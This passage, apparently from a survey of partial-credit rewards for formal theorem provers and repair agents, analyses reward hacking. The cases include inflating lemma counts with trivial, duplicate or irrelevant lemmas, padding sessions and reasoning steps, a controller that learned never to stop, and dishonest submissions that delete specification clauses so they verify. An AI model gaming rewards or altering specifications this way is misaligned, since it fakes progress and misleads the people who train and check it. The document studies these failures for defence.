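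| Tactic | Goals before | Goals after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split off n = 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Prove P(0) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Split off n = 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Prove P(1) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

After ten rounds, the scores add up to 5. The model has proved P(0) to P(9), but the remaining goal covers infinitely many numbers and is normally as hard as the original. Closing that goal would add only 1. The trick is also harder to spot than proving 1 = 1 over and over, because a mathematician might check small cases too.

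Averaging the scores over all tactics limits the gain. The ten rounds then score 0.25, the same as a single round. But the model could split off nine small cases with one tactic and prove them all with another. The number of goals would go from 1 to 10 and back to 1, so the two tactics would score 0 and 0.9, an average of 0.45.

All of this is a prediction. Ji and colleagues gave the bonus only for accepted proofs, so their model could not have earned anything from small cases alone. It could have added small cases to proofs it could finish anyway, but there is no report that it did. The danger would be much greater if a designer used the same formula to give partial credit for failed proofs.

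Potential-based shaping on the number of open goals would remove the net reward a model gets from splitting off small cases and closing them, because splitting off each case would subtract as much reward as closing it adds.

When a tactic in AlphaProof splits a goal into independent parts, Hubert and colleagues score the result by the part that needs the most further tactics, rather than by the number of open goals or the sum over all parts. If three subgoals need two, five and three more tactics, the score is −5 rather than −10. Proving P(0) doesn't improve this score, because the general case still needs the most tactics, and the splitting tactic itself subtracts another point. The rule requires an estimate of how far each open goal is from a proof. AlphaProof's neural network learns to make this estimate from the system's earlier attempts, whereas a script that only counts goals can't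 distinguish the hard case from the easy ones.

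## Rewarding proved lemmas and closed subgoals

A single tactic is a very small unit of progress, so a reward can count proved lemmas instead. The model proposes intermediate statements and earns credit for each one it proves, even if the theorem itself stays unproved.

Suppose a proof needs five lemmas and the model proves each one, independently, in half of its attempts. It proves all five in 1 attempt in 32, so eight attempts at the whole proof have about a 22% chance of producing at least one complete proof. If the training script checks the lemmas separately and keeps whatever passes, the same eight attempts have about a 98% chance of yielding proofs of all five. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Proof Generation in Lean 4* starts from the problem that success falls exponentially as proofs get longer. It reports that reinforcement learning can train a model to decompose proofs,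 and that working with lemmas helps training get past plateaus.

The difficulty is that the model chooses the lemmas, and it can choose easy ones.

### Four lemmas out of five

Lagrange's four-square theorem states that every positive whole number is a sum of four squares, where zero counts as a square. For example, 7 is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1. A model might split the theorem like this:

| Lemma | What it takes to prove |
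|---|---|
| 1 is a sum of four squares | 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 |
| 2 is a sum of four squares | 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 |
| The product of two sums of four squares is another one | A known identity, which `ring` can check |
| Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes | A standard library fact |
| Every odd prime is a sum of four squares | Nearly all the work |

The five lemmas together imply the theorem. If the model proves the first four and gives up on the last, a reward for the share of lemmas proved gives it 80% of full credit. But it has made almost no progress toward the theorem, because the remaining lemma is about as hard as the theorem itself.

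In a better attempt, the model handles the easy parts inside the main proof and splits the hard lemma into the two steps of the standard argument. The first step shows that for every odd prime p, some multiple mp with 0 < m < p is a sum of four squares. The second shows that if m is greater than 1, a smaller positive multiple of p is also a sum of four squares. The model proves the first step, which is real progress, and scores 50%. If the other six attempts in a group of eight score 0, GRPO gives the trivial attempt an advantage of 2.19 and the better one 1.16.

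### Keeping the lemmas when the theorem fails

Dong, Mahankali and Ma (2024), in *Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Isabelle, an interactive prover like Lean. The model could state new lemmas in the middle of a proof and use them as if they were proved. It then wrote a separate proof for each lemma, in which it could propose further lemmas. They did not base the reward on the number of lemmas.

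Isabelle checked each proof on the assumption that the lemmas it used were true. A statement earned a reward of 1 if its proof passed and the model had proved every lemma it depended on. If a theorem relied on two lemmas and the model proved only one, the theorem got 0 but the proved lemma still got 1. Training then reinforced that lemma's proof as the answer to a separate problem.

The proof that proposed the lemmas was a different training example, with its own weight:

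$$w = \gamma^{h}\prod_{i=1}^{k} V(l_i)$$

Here h is the length of the proof and γ is about 0.9995, so longer proofs count slightly less. $V(l_i)$ is a second model's estimate of the chance that the prover can prove lemma $l_i$. The weight is zero if the theorem doesn't follow from the lemmas.

Since no V is greater than 1, an extra lemma can never raise the weight. In the four-square example, suppose V is 0.99 for each easy lemma and 0.02 for the hard one. Their product is 0.019, slightly less than the hard lemma's own 0.02.

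One obvious way to game the weight is to restate the theorem as a lemma and cite it in one line. A model with a 30% chance of proving the theorem would then get a weight of about 0.3 without doing any work. Dong and colleagues therefore discarded any proof with a lemma that directly implied the theorem. They also removed lemmas that the proof didn't need.

They tested on the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library of Isabelle proofs, with 16 attempts per theorem, and on MiniF2F with 64:

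| Model | Archive test set | Newer archive entries | MiniF2F test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes proofs directly, before reinforcement learning | 43.4% | 39.4% | 40.6% |
| Writes proofs directly, after | 42.4% | 37.7% | 38.9% |
| Proposes lemmas, before reinforcement learning | 40.8% | 36.5% | 39.3% |
| Proposes lemmas, after | 45.5% | 39.5% | 39.3% |

Reinforcement learning with lemmas raised the model's score on the main test set by 4.7 percentage points, but 2.6 of those points only recovered what the model had lost by learning to propose lemmas. The trained model matched the model that wrote proofs directly on newer entries and still did worse than it on MiniF2F. Most of the improvement came from theorems whose human proofs had a shallow lemma structure.

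Still, reinforcement learning without lemmas made the model worse on all three sets, so the lemmas seem to have helped. They probably worked as extra practice problems, since 37.7% of the lemmas the model proved in training were not in its dataset.

### Goals that the model sets for itself

*Bourbaki* (Zimmer, Ji and colleagues, 2025) treats the model's own `have` statements as goals. Each new statement goes on top of a stack, and the model works on it until Lean accepts a proof, then returns to the goal underneath. The formal objective adds λ times the reward for the current goal to the reward for the theorem. If λ were 0.1, proving ten trivial facts would earn about as much as proving the theorem.

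However, they did not train a model on this objective. They used a related score to decide which partial proofs a search should extend. The score was based on a partial proof's depth and how many of its intermediate statements were already proved. On PutnamBench, a set of 658 university competition problems, the system solved 26, then a record for models of its size. With 128 samples per problem, the search raised the total for one existing prover from 15 to 23. By May 2026, a system cited by Tan had solved nearly 88% of PutnamBench.

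A count of closed goals is much safer for guiding a search than for training a model. A search that favors partial proofs full of trivial facts wastes some compute, but it doesn't change the model, so the bias can't grow from one problem to the next. The *Bourbaki* results suggest that the count is a usable guide when no model is being trained to increase it, but they don't separate the count's contribution from that of the tree search.

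Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) made more limited use of planned lemmas in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*. Their model reasons in ordinary language and plans a series of lemmas before writing the Lean proof. The main reward was pass-or-fail. Because the finished proofs often departed from the plan, they added a consistency reward early in training that penalized proofs for leaving out any planned `have` lemma. They state, without giving a figure, that this improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps.

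This reward depends on keeping lemmas, so the model gains nothing by adding more. But the model also writes the plan, so it could avoid the penalty by planning fewer lemmas or ones with less content. This is a prediction, and the model has little time to learn to do this because the reward is used only in the early steps.

### Ways to inflate a lemma count

There are at least five ways to raise a count of proved lemmas without getting closer to the theorem:

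| Method | Seen in training? |
|---|---|
| Prove trivial facts | Mostly simple lemmas seen; as a way to raise a count, predicted |
| Prove the same lemma twice | Reworded copies of known lemmas seen |
| Cut one lemma into many | Predicted |
| Restate the theorem as a lemma | Predicted |
| Prove true but irrelevant lemmas | Seen |

All three observations come from Dong and colleagues, whose scheme didn't base rewards on the number of lemmas. They show what a model tends to propose rather than a model learning to exploit such a reward.

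One of their reworded copies is the lemma that if a set A is contained in a set B, then A has at most as many elements as B. The library already had this lemma written with an arrow, and the model wrote it with the keywords `assumes` and `shows`. Dong and colleagues regard such copies as harmless extra training data. That is reasonable in their scheme, where a copy is one more exercise, but a reward that counted proved lemmas would give another point for each copy.

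The irrelevant lemma came up when the model tried to prove a theorem about graphs, that the shortest path from a vertex to itself has length 0. The model proposed and correctly proved the lemma that the shortest path between two vertices is no longer than any other path between them. Its proof of the theorem contained mistakes and failed, but training still reinforced the proof of the lemma.

Splitting lemmas is especially effective when the reward is the fraction of lemmas proved. A model that has proved one of two lemmas scores 50%, but if it splits the proved lemma into ten, it scores 10 out of 11, or 91%.

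Models may restate the theorem without being trained to do so. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Goedel-Code-Prover* that when leading models try to break up a proof about a program, the subgoals are often false or no simpler than the original goal.

### Counting only the lemmas that a proof uses

The natural defence against irrelevant lemmas is to count a lemma only if the final proof of the theorem uses it. But then no lemma counts until the model proves the theorem. A group of eight failed attempts gets eight zeros, which is the problem partial credit was meant to fix.

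The count of used lemmas affects the reward only after a proof succeeds, when partial credit is no longer useful. It can even do harm, because if each used lemma adds 0.1, a proof split into twelve lemmas scores higher than an equally valid proof with two.

A looser version of the reward can give a model credit for a decomposition before it has proved either the lemmas or the theorem. The environment assumes all the proposed lemmas and checks whether the theorem follows from them. Dong and colleagues and Li and colleagues both do this.

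But a false lemma can imply anything. Li and colleagues therefore test every lemma on random inputs and reject the whole decomposition if they find a counterexample. On three sets of programs, 32–46% of their trained model's runs contained at least one lemma that failed this test. Lean also rejected 45–59% of the proposed decompositions because the proof of the goal from the lemmas did not check. Many decompositions therefore fail even this looser test. Random testing can also miss a false lemma whose counterexamples are rare, such as one that fails only for a single very large number.

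The two groups define "use" differently. Li and colleagues require the proof to cite every lemma. Dong and colleagues remove the references to a lemma and check whether the proof still works, which is stricter but takes extra checking for each lemma. A model could probably defeat either test by citing a trivial fact in a step that could be proved without it, and writing the step so that it fails when the citation is removed.

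Neither test helps with the four-square example, because that proof uses all five lemmas. A use test removes irrelevant lemmas but doesn't measure whether the relevant ones are equally hard to prove.

### Scoring by the hardest lemma

Li and colleagues deal with uneven difficulty by letting the largest lemma dominate the score. They measure the size d of a statement by counting its operators, such as "for all", "and", "=" and calls to functions. For a goal G and lemmas $L_1, \dots, L_k$ that pass both checks, the score is

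$$S = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\bar d}{d(G)}\right), \qquad \bar d = T\log\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{d(L_i)/T}$$

If the lemmas fail either check, S is 0. The quantity $\bar d$ is a smooth version of the maximum, and T sets how smooth it is.

In the paper's example, a goal of size 18 splits into lemmas of sizes 7 and 8. With T = 1, chosen here for illustration, $\bar d$ is about 8.3 and the score is 0.54. If the model instead proposes four lemmas of size 2 and one of size 18, $\bar d$ is just above 18 and the score is 0. For k lemmas of equal size d, $\bar d$ is d + T log k, so splitting a lemma into k equal pieces raises the score only if each piece is smaller than the original by more than T log k.

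The score predicts whether the system later finds a proof. On Verina, a set of 189 programs, it ranked a decomposition that led to a proof above one that didn't about 90% of the time. Training on the score with GRPO raised the success rate from 66.1% to 68.8% with 32 runs per program, or about five more programs. With fewer runs, the gain was between 1.1 and 3.2 percentage points. Li and colleagues had the resources for only one training run, so chance could account for some of the improvement. Most of the system's performance came from supervised training and search.

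The score relies on size, which is only a rough guide to difficulty. In the four-square example, the lemma about odd primes has slightly more operators than the theorem, so the trivial split correctly scores 0. But the statement about multiples of p is longer still, so a model that found the key idea would also score 0. Proofs by induction often have this problem because they tend to need a statement stronger and longer than the theorem. Li and colleagues designed the score for proofs about programs, where breaking a specification into shorter properties is more often the right approach.

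A model that can add definitions might also shrink a statement without making it easier to prove, by giving a long formula a one-word name and using that name in the lemma. This lowers the count unless the counter expands the definition. This is a prediction, though Li and colleagues list their purely syntactic count as a limitation.

### Paying more for difficult or novel lemmas

Difficulty can instead be measured by how often the prover succeeds. If it proves a lemma in a share s of its attempts, the lemma can be worth 1 − s. A lemma it proves 99% of the time is worth 0.01, and one it proves 10% of the time is worth 0.9.

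This gives trivial facts almost no reward, but it also rewards needless difficulty. A model can raise its reward by adding complicated, pointless conditions to a simple fact. Something similar has happened in self-play, where one model invents theorems for another to prove. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) report that the inventing model tends to produce theorems that are artificially complex and not fundamental.

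*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) sets the reward for theorems that the prover can sometimes solve to 1 − s, multiplied by a score from another language model, the guide. The guide gives higher scores to theorems that relate to an unsolved target, have a simple conclusion and contain no redundant conditions. The developers developed these criteria by reading the invented theorems during a long trial run and instructing the guide to lower the score for each flaw they found. The guide may well work, but it makes part of the reward depend on a language model's judgement, which a proof checker was supposed to make unnecessary.

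A model that both proposes and proves the lemmas can also make an easy lemma look difficult by sometimes failing to prove it. If s is the model's success rate on a lemma and each success earns 1 − s, the average reward per attempt is s(1 − s). This is 0 if the model always succeeds and highest, at 0.25, if it fails half the time. Nobody has reported a model doing this, and taking s from a separate, fixed prover would prevent it.

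A novelty filter gives no credit for a lemma that the model or the library already has. Comparing text catches exact duplicates with little compute, but it would miss the reworded lemma about set sizes. Using the verifier to check whether two lemmas are equivalent can't separate rewordings from new lemmas, because any two proved statements imply each other. The filter has to check whether one lemma follows from the other by a very short or simple proof, and someone has to decide how short or simple. The filter also doesn't exclude irrelevant lemmas, which are often the most novel.

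*CompassPlay* (2026) tries to reward novelty only when it is useful. It multiplies a novelty score by a measure of whether training on the invented theorem would move the prover in the same direction as training on a verified proof of a real theorem.

### Fixing the list and its order

A model can't inflate the number of lemmas if it doesn't choose them. Ren and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, a larger general-purpose model, split difficult theorems into subgoals. Each subgoal became a separate training problem, scored only as solved or not, so the prover had no percentage to inflate. A theorem too hard to prove as a whole can still provide several useful problems. But this gives the prover no practice in choosing lemmas, and a poor plan produces subgoals that are false or don't help.

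A fixed list can also include an order. TopoVerus, the system in *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples*, orders loop invariants in Verus. In its example, a binary search keeps two positions, `low` and `high`, on either side of the part of the array still to search. Some invariants state that these positions are in range. Others state that everything to the left of `low` is smaller than the target and everything to the right of `high` is larger. Verus can't establish the second group without the first.

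The system finds such dependencies by experiment. Before training, it takes a verified program, keeps different subsets of its invariants, and runs Verus on each. If one invariant appears only in successful subsets that also contain another, it depends on that other one. The reward during training is

$$R_{\text{dep}} = \frac{\text{reference invariants present}}{\text{all reference invariants}} \times \frac{\text{dependencies in the right order}}{\text{dependencies among those present}}$$

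The product of the two fractions is added, with a fixed weight, to the ordinary reward for passing the verifier. If the invariants present have no dependencies to put in order, the second fraction counts as 1. In the binary search, a repair that contains four of the five invariants, with three quarters of their dependencies in order, scores 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 before weighting.

The method needs a verified solution for every training problem. It also needs many runs of the verifier, because n invariants have $2^n - 1$ non-empty subsets. The programs had a median of only three invariants, so analysing 531 of them took 9,216 runs and roughly an hour. For programs with more than eight invariants, the system stopped after 256 runs and used an approximate answer.

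On 471 repair tasks, a model trained with this reward solved 61.6% on the first try, compared with 53.7% for one trained only on the verifier's verdict. That is 37 more tasks, 30 of them from a single set of programs with obfuscated variable names. This is some of the better evidence for partial credit, but it doesn't show that the order of the invariants matters. The experiment added both fractions at once, so the gain may come from the list of invariants alone. A model can also satisfy the order requirement by sorting its invariants, without proving any of them.

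A bigger weakness is that the reward compares text. An invariant counts as present if it matches a reference exactly or if the two share at least 60% of their distinct tokens. In one of the paper's own examples, a mistaken invariant covers all positions i with `high <= i` instead of `high < i`. If tokens are split at spaces, the wrong invariant shares nine of ten with the right one, so it would earn full credit. A correct invariant worded differently might earn none. No one has reported a model exploiting this, and hidden probes like those of Ma and colleagues would avoid it because they rely on the verifier instead of matching text.

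## Rewards paid during long repair sessions

Many provers now work in sessions, in which the model submits a program, reads the verifier's errors and tries again. Ma and colleagues' environment allows up to 20 turns. The designer has to combine the partial scores into one reward or give a reward at every turn, and this choice changes what the model gains from continuing.

Suppose each submission gets a partial score between 0 and 1 and none of them verifies. Four ways of scoring the session give:

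| Scores in the session | Sum of scores | Sum of changes, starting from 0 | Lowest score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.6, then stop | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.3, then 0.6 eleven times | 6.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.6, then stop | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| No submission | 0 | 0 | none | none |

If the designer rewards the model with its score at every turn, the second session yields more than seven times as much reward as the first, although the model proves nothing more. The other three rules remove that gain, but using the lowest score penalizes a model for submitting a rough draft and then improving it. The session in the last row has no submissions, and therefore no lowest or best score, so the designer needs to choose a reward for it under either of those rules.

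### A repair agent that learned not to stop

Two Stanford students ran a small test of per-step rewards for repairing faulty Python programs in a 2026 course project. A 7-billion-parameter code model wrote all the code and tests. The students trained only a controller, a neural network with 6,729 parameters that chose what the code model should do next.

The controller had eight actions: making a small edit, making a larger rewrite, writing a new test, criticizing the code, revising it, inspecting it, running the tests, and stopping. Its input was 30 numbers rather than the code itself. These included how many tests were failing, its last three actions, and how many steps it had used. A session ended when the controller stopped or after 20 steps.

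The students compared three rewards. The sparse reward paid 1 if the controller stopped with all the visible tests passing, and 0 otherwise. The cost-aware reward subtracted a charge at the end for the text generated and the tests run. The shaped reward added these payments to the sparse one:

| Event | Payment |
|---|---|
| First test run after an edit | +0.02 |
| Each test that no longer fails | +0.05 |
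| New valid test | +0.05 |
| New test that exposes an existing bug | +0.10 |
| Stopping without having tested | −0.05 |
| Repeating the previous action | −0.02 |
| Syntax error | −0.05 |
| Writing too many redundant tests | −0.02 |

Each reward got five training runs with different random seeds, and the students tested the results on 29 problems that they had not used for training:

| Reward | Problems solved | Share of actions that ran tests | Share that stopped | Steps per session |
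|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 73.6% | 8–9% | 15% | 6.4 |
| Cost-aware | 78.2% | 8–9% | 19% | 5.2 |
| Shaped | 0% | 31% | 4% | 14.5 |

All five shaped runs ended with a solve rate of zero, but four had first learned the task. About a seventh of the way through training, those four solved eight or nine problems in a sample of ten. Three later fell to zero, and the fourth followed soon after. The fifth run never solved any problems.

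A controller that picked its actions at random solved 48%, so bad repairs can't explain the zero. More likely, the other controller scored zero because a repair counted only if the controller stopped. In testing, it always took its most probable action, which was probably never to stop, since stopping had a probability of 4%.

### What the bonuses could pay

The final reward of 1 looks large beside payments of 0.02 to 0.10, but a session has room for many of them. These are the totals for 20 steps, before any penalty for redundant tests:

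| What the controller does | Total |
|---|---|
| Alternates between editing and running the tests | 0.20 |
| Alternates between writing a valid new test and running the tests | 0.50 |
| The same, and every new test exposes a bug | 1.50 |
| Stops at once with a working program | 1.00 |

Alternating also avoids the penalty for repeating an action. With 15 steps left, writing tests that expose bugs earns about 1.1 in further reward, which is more than stopping earns even when the program is certain to pass. If the new tests are valid but expose no bugs, the remaining steps add about 0.38, so stopping is better only if the program has more than a 38% chance of passing.

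An earlier version of the reward paid 0.02 for every test run after an edit. The students limited this to the first test run, but all five training runs still collapsed. The limit may have made little difference because 31% of 14.5 steps is about 4.5 test runs, worth at most 0.09 in total, and the payments for writing tests could be many times larger. The students did not remove the payments one at a time, so which of them caused the collapse is still a guess.

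The controller would score higher if it collected bonuses for 19 steps and stopped on the 20th to get the final reward of 1, rather than never stopping. It probably failed to learn this because it stopped at random moments early in training. Each early stop prevented further bonuses, so training made stopping less likely at every step, including the last.

This student project tested one set of bonuses on a tiny controller with short training, and it used tests instead of proofs. The controller had little to contribute because the code model on its own solved 79.3% with a single call. The sparse reward barely changed the controller during training, so the result is better evidence of how bonuses do harm than of how well sparse rewards teach. *What Broke & Why* describes the same pattern beyond tiny controllers, in web agents that earned a reward for each step of a form and learned to fill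 in fields forever without submitting.

### Padding and silence in proof sessions

Ma and colleagues report the same tendency in a much larger model working with Dafny, though they give no figures. When each turn earns credit, they write, an unproductive extra turn has a slightly positive value, and the model learns to pad its sessions. They therefore reward the whole session once, using the score of its best submission.

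Under that rule, sessions generally got shorter while the models became more persistent. The figures below compare the first and last quarters of the held-out sessions in each 35-billion-parameter run:

| Task | Submissions per session | Failed first submissions that still ended in a proof |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, code generation | 2.28 → 1.98 | 38.2% → 53.7% |
| DafnyBench, annotation repair | 2.40 → 2.72 | 42.9% → 47.2% |
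| SWE-Proof, code generation | 1.84 → 1.24 | 27.6% → 89.3% |
| SWE-Proof, annotation repair | 3.72 → 3.04 | 9.1% → 48.8% |

The one increase came with more recoveries, so it doesn't look like padding. In the last quarter, the models tried again after 98–100% of failed first submissions, depending on the run, and changed the program in 90–99% of those retries. Ma and colleagues also apply a 0.25 penalty for resubmitting an identical program and for a turn with no usable action. They cap the total, since six wasted turns would otherwise add up to 1.5, the same penalty as never submitting.

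A model can also fail by submitting nothing, so this scheme applies a penalty of 1.5 to sessions with no submission. Ma and colleagues found that without the penalty, the share of these sessions rose over the first 20 training steps.

Submitting can even score worse on average than submitting nothing. Before training, the models altered the specification in 10–45% of submissions, depending on model size, and such submissions score between −1 and 0. If 40% of submissions score −0.5 and the rest score 0.3, the average is −0.02. A model that gets one submission would then do better to submit nothing, unless that is penalized.

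Ma and colleagues also tested the models on three sets of programs not used in training. The share of sessions that ended without a submission fell from 2–13% before training, depending on the set and the task, to zero afterward. This is consistent with the purpose of the penalty, but every trained model was trained with it, so the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of training in general.

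A penalty for every turn would discourage padding more directly, but it would also make giving up more attractive. If each turn subtracted 0.1, an honest 20-turn session that scored 0 would end at −2, below the −1.5 for silence. The penalty would have to stay under 0.075 per turn for the longest honest failure to score above silence. The Stanford students' reward penalized text and test runs, and their controller stopped sooner and solved slightly more problems, but their tasks were easy enough that stopping early rarely meant giving up.

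### A value function that learned the penalties

Before settling on GRPO, Ma and colleagues trained the 35-billion-parameter model with a learned value function, as in PPO, which is a second model that predicts the reward. In those runs, the training reward rose while the share of held-out programs that passed verification fell.

They blame the shape of the reward. The obligation ratio changes in small amounts and is hard to predict from an unfinished session, while the penalties are large and can often be predicted from surface features of a program. The value function therefore learned to predict the penalties and largely ignored how much of the proof was complete.

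If the predictor could forecast every penalty exactly, subtracting its prediction from the reward would leave only the obligation ratio. But Ma and colleagues used generalized advantage estimation, which also credits an action with the change in predicted reward that follows it. If the prediction rises from −1 to 0.3 as soon as the program begins to look acceptable, the tokens just before that change get most of the credit, and a better invariant that barely moves the prediction gets almost none. This mechanism is likely, but Ma and colleagues publish no measurements that would confirm it.

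GRPO has no value function to mislead, but large penalties can still drown out the partial scores. Take a group of eight sessions in which four score 0.2, three score 0.5 and one never submits:

| Session | Advantage | Advantage if the silent session had scored 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores 0.5 | +0.64 | +1.29 |
| Scores 0.2 | +0.16 | −0.77 |
| Never submits | −2.58 | – |

When the group includes the silent session, training reinforces even the weaker partial proofs. The graded score steers training toward the stronger ones only once penalties have become rare, as they did in these runs.

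Value functions don't always fail in this way. *Stop Summation* compared several algorithms on written mathematics, and the one with a value function learned a little more slowly than the others but was slightly more stable towards the end. The rewards in that comparison included no large penalties that could dominate the value function's predictions.

### Repeated steps in written mathematics

The clearest measurements of padding come from mathematical solutions written in ordinary language, where a second model scores each step. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* used a reward of 5 for a correct answer and added the score of each step, which could be at most 1. Plausible opening steps scored above 0.9, so six of them earned more than a correct answer.

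The model learned to add steps. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it began with headings such as "Understand pattern", which each scored over 0.9, and then added steps that consisted of one word or an emoji. These later steps still scored between 0.1 and 0.2 each, bringing the total reward for the response to 146.

| Reward for the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Accuracy on the MATH benchmark |
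|---|---|
| No training | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer and step scores | 11.2% |
| Step scores capped at zero | 30.3% |
| Changes in step scores | 30.7% |
| Both fixes | 31.4% |

The 11.2% figure comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because accuracy later got even worse. The cap subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero, so a good step earns nothing and a bad one loses reward. The second fix telescopes, like potential-based shaping. Both prevented the collapse, but together they beat the reward for correct answers alone by less than one percentage point, so most of their benefit came from undoing the harm the step scores had caused.

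A flat penalty per step worked less well. When the researchers padded correct solutions, some padded versions still scored above the originals, because the reward for a repeated step could exceed the penalty.

*Stop Summation* replaces the sum with the minimum. If step w has the lowest score in a solution of n steps, the credit for step t is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w\end{cases}$$

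When the reward is the lowest step score, padding a solution with extra steps can't raise it. When the reward was the sum of the step scores, training collapsed at training step 25. The model had learned to write introductory thinking, which scored well, and to leave out the solution, where it could make mistakes. By training step 80, its average over five benchmarks was around 30%, down from 39.5% before training. With the lowest score as the reward, the best saved version reached 49.3% without using any correct answers, slightly above the 48.3% from a reward for correct answers.

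Around training step 270, the model began to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or with nothing at all. The minimum rule had stopped padding, but it gave these replies high scores because a response with almost no steps has no bad step to lower its minimum. Every run that relied on step scores alone eventually produced replies like these.

Including correct answers for about 800 of the 8,000 training problems kept training stable, and the average reached 53.3%. That is 5 points higher than with correct answers alone, but a single competition test accounts for 4.5 of those points, so the improvement is less general than it looks from the average. A proof checker can give a verdict on every problem, not just a tenth of them. But on problems where nothing verifies, that verdict can't distinguish an empty submission from a serious attempt, so empty submissions still need a separate penalty.

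*PRPO* (2026) objects that taking the minimum score discards the scores of all the other steps, especially the high ones. The objection is stronger for repair sessions, where a poor first draft is normal. A session's best score is a more suitable reward than its lowest, which would teach the model to submit late or only once.

### Paying for process only after success

Outcome gating rewards good intermediate work only if the final result is correct, so a session that accumulates bonuses but never finishes receives none of them.

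Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, used this to train a model that reasons in words before writing a program. (The method first appeared under the name Posterior-GRPO.) A learned scorer rates the reasoning between 0 and 1. The total reward for an attempt is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{tests}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{tests}} = 1]\,R_{\text{reasoning}}$$

The first term is 1 if the answer is correctly formatted. The second is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The last term adds the reasoning score only if the program passes.

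Without the gate, the reasoning score rose to nearly 1 within 50 training steps while the programs stopped improving. Fan and colleagues also tried a softer gate, which multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests passed and did better than no gate but worse than the strict one. With the strict gate, the model averaged 58.5% on four programming benchmarks, compared with 54.9% for the same training without a reasoning score and 50.4% before training. On one of the benchmarks, it also used 23.4% fewer tokens than the model trained without the score, so it wasn't padding its reasoning.

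A gate would have removed the Stanford controller's incentive to keep going, but the controller could still have padded the session by writing ten tests, stopped with a working program, and received up to 1.5 in bonuses on top of the final reward of 1. A gated reward therefore also needs a ceiling on the bonuses, like the one Fan and colleagues put on their reasoning score, which applies however long the reasoning is.

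The gate's cost falls on unsolved problems. *HaPRL* (2026), which applies a gate to agents that search for visual information, states this directly: groups in which every answer is wrong stay at zero. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, measured the share of mathematics problems on which a model earned no reward in any attempt:

| Model | Problem set | Before training | After one pass of GRPO |
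|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | MATH | 45.6% | 39.9% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | DAPO-MATH (harder) | 82.9% | 78.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | MATH | 41.7% | 39.3% |
| 7 billion parameters | DAPO-MATH (harder) | 79.2% | 77.5% |

Rewarding the model only when it succeeds would leave it with no signal to learn from on about four fifths of the harder problem set, and ordinary training hardly reduced that share.

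VeriGate therefore gates the other way round. It uses step scores only when every attempt in the group has failed:

| Group | Gate that opens on success | VeriGate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts fail | No signal | Step scores |
| Some succeed | Verdict, plus process scores for the successes | Verdict only |
| All succeed | Process scores | No signal |

Agrawal and colleagues report that this raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one. It also reduced reward hacking compared with using the step scores alone as the reward.

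But VeriGate uses the step scores where they are least reliable. Agrawal and colleagues found that their learned scorer matched real correctness fairly well on easier problems and much less well on the hardest set. Their formula may also encourage padding, because it credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. Suppose one failed attempt has three steps, another has six, and every step scores 0.9. The first step of the long attempt then gets an advantage of +1.84, and the first step of the short attempt gets 0. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a change affecting every step in the group equally gains nothing, but padding lengthens only one attempt. Padding is a prediction from the formula, and they don't report seeing it.

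A process reward can give a model a signal on problems it can't yet solve, but a rising count of useful-looking actions is weak evidence of progress toward solving them. *RLVP* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in real software. With a reward for outcomes only, the model took about 1.5 productive actions per session throughout training. With a process reward, that number rose steadily, and the model learned to investigate, test and edit. It solved essentially nothing under either reward, and *RLVP* calls the change in behavior only a plausible precursor to success. The Stanford controller also tested more and more while it solved less.

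*What Broke & Why* recommends splitting the reward into parts and making only some of them conditional on success. The model earns rewards for valid structure and safe behaviour even when it fails. Rewards for progress depend on a check of the task's actual state, not on which actions the model took. Rewards for extras such as efficiency apply only after success, with a soft gate until the model succeeds some of the time.

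A small result from Fan and colleagues supports such a split. They combined their gated reasoning score with an ungated scale that gives −1 for code that doesn't compile, −0.6 for a crash, −0.3 for failed tests and 1 for a full pass. After 400 training steps, the model trained with the combination solved 27.1% of a set of programming problems, compared with 25.3% for the gated reward alone and 24.1% for the scale alone. But on the hardest problems, the combination did worst of the three, at 6.9%.

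## Scoring dishonest proofs below honest partial ones

All these schemes give the highest reward to a submission that the verifier accepts, but a model can get that reward without a proof by changing the specification or by assuming what it was supposed to prove.

With a pass-or-fail reward, a training script can give 0 to any submission that fails an integrity audit. Partial credit needs a stronger rule, because cheating also raises the partial score. The obligation ratio counts every obligation on its fixed list as met unless the verifier reports a failure. If a model deletes a postcondition, the verifier can't report a failure for it, so the printed formula counts it as met. Adding an assumption also makes every obligation that follows from it count as met.

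In the earlier array search, suppose the three postconditions are the only obligations. An honest loop whose only invariant keeps `pos` in range proves two of them, for a ratio of 0.67. A dishonest submission deletes the third postcondition and immediately returns the array's length, and because it verifies, its ratio is 1. If the script's only penalty were withholding the bonus for a full proof, the dishonest submission would still score higher. In a group with seven of the honest submissions, GRPO would give it an advantage of +2.65.

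### The full score

Ma and colleagues therefore subtract penalties from the ratio Ω:

$$s = \Omega - 1\cdot[\text{specification altered}] - 3\cdot[\text{proof check failed}] + 2\cdot[\text{verified}]$$

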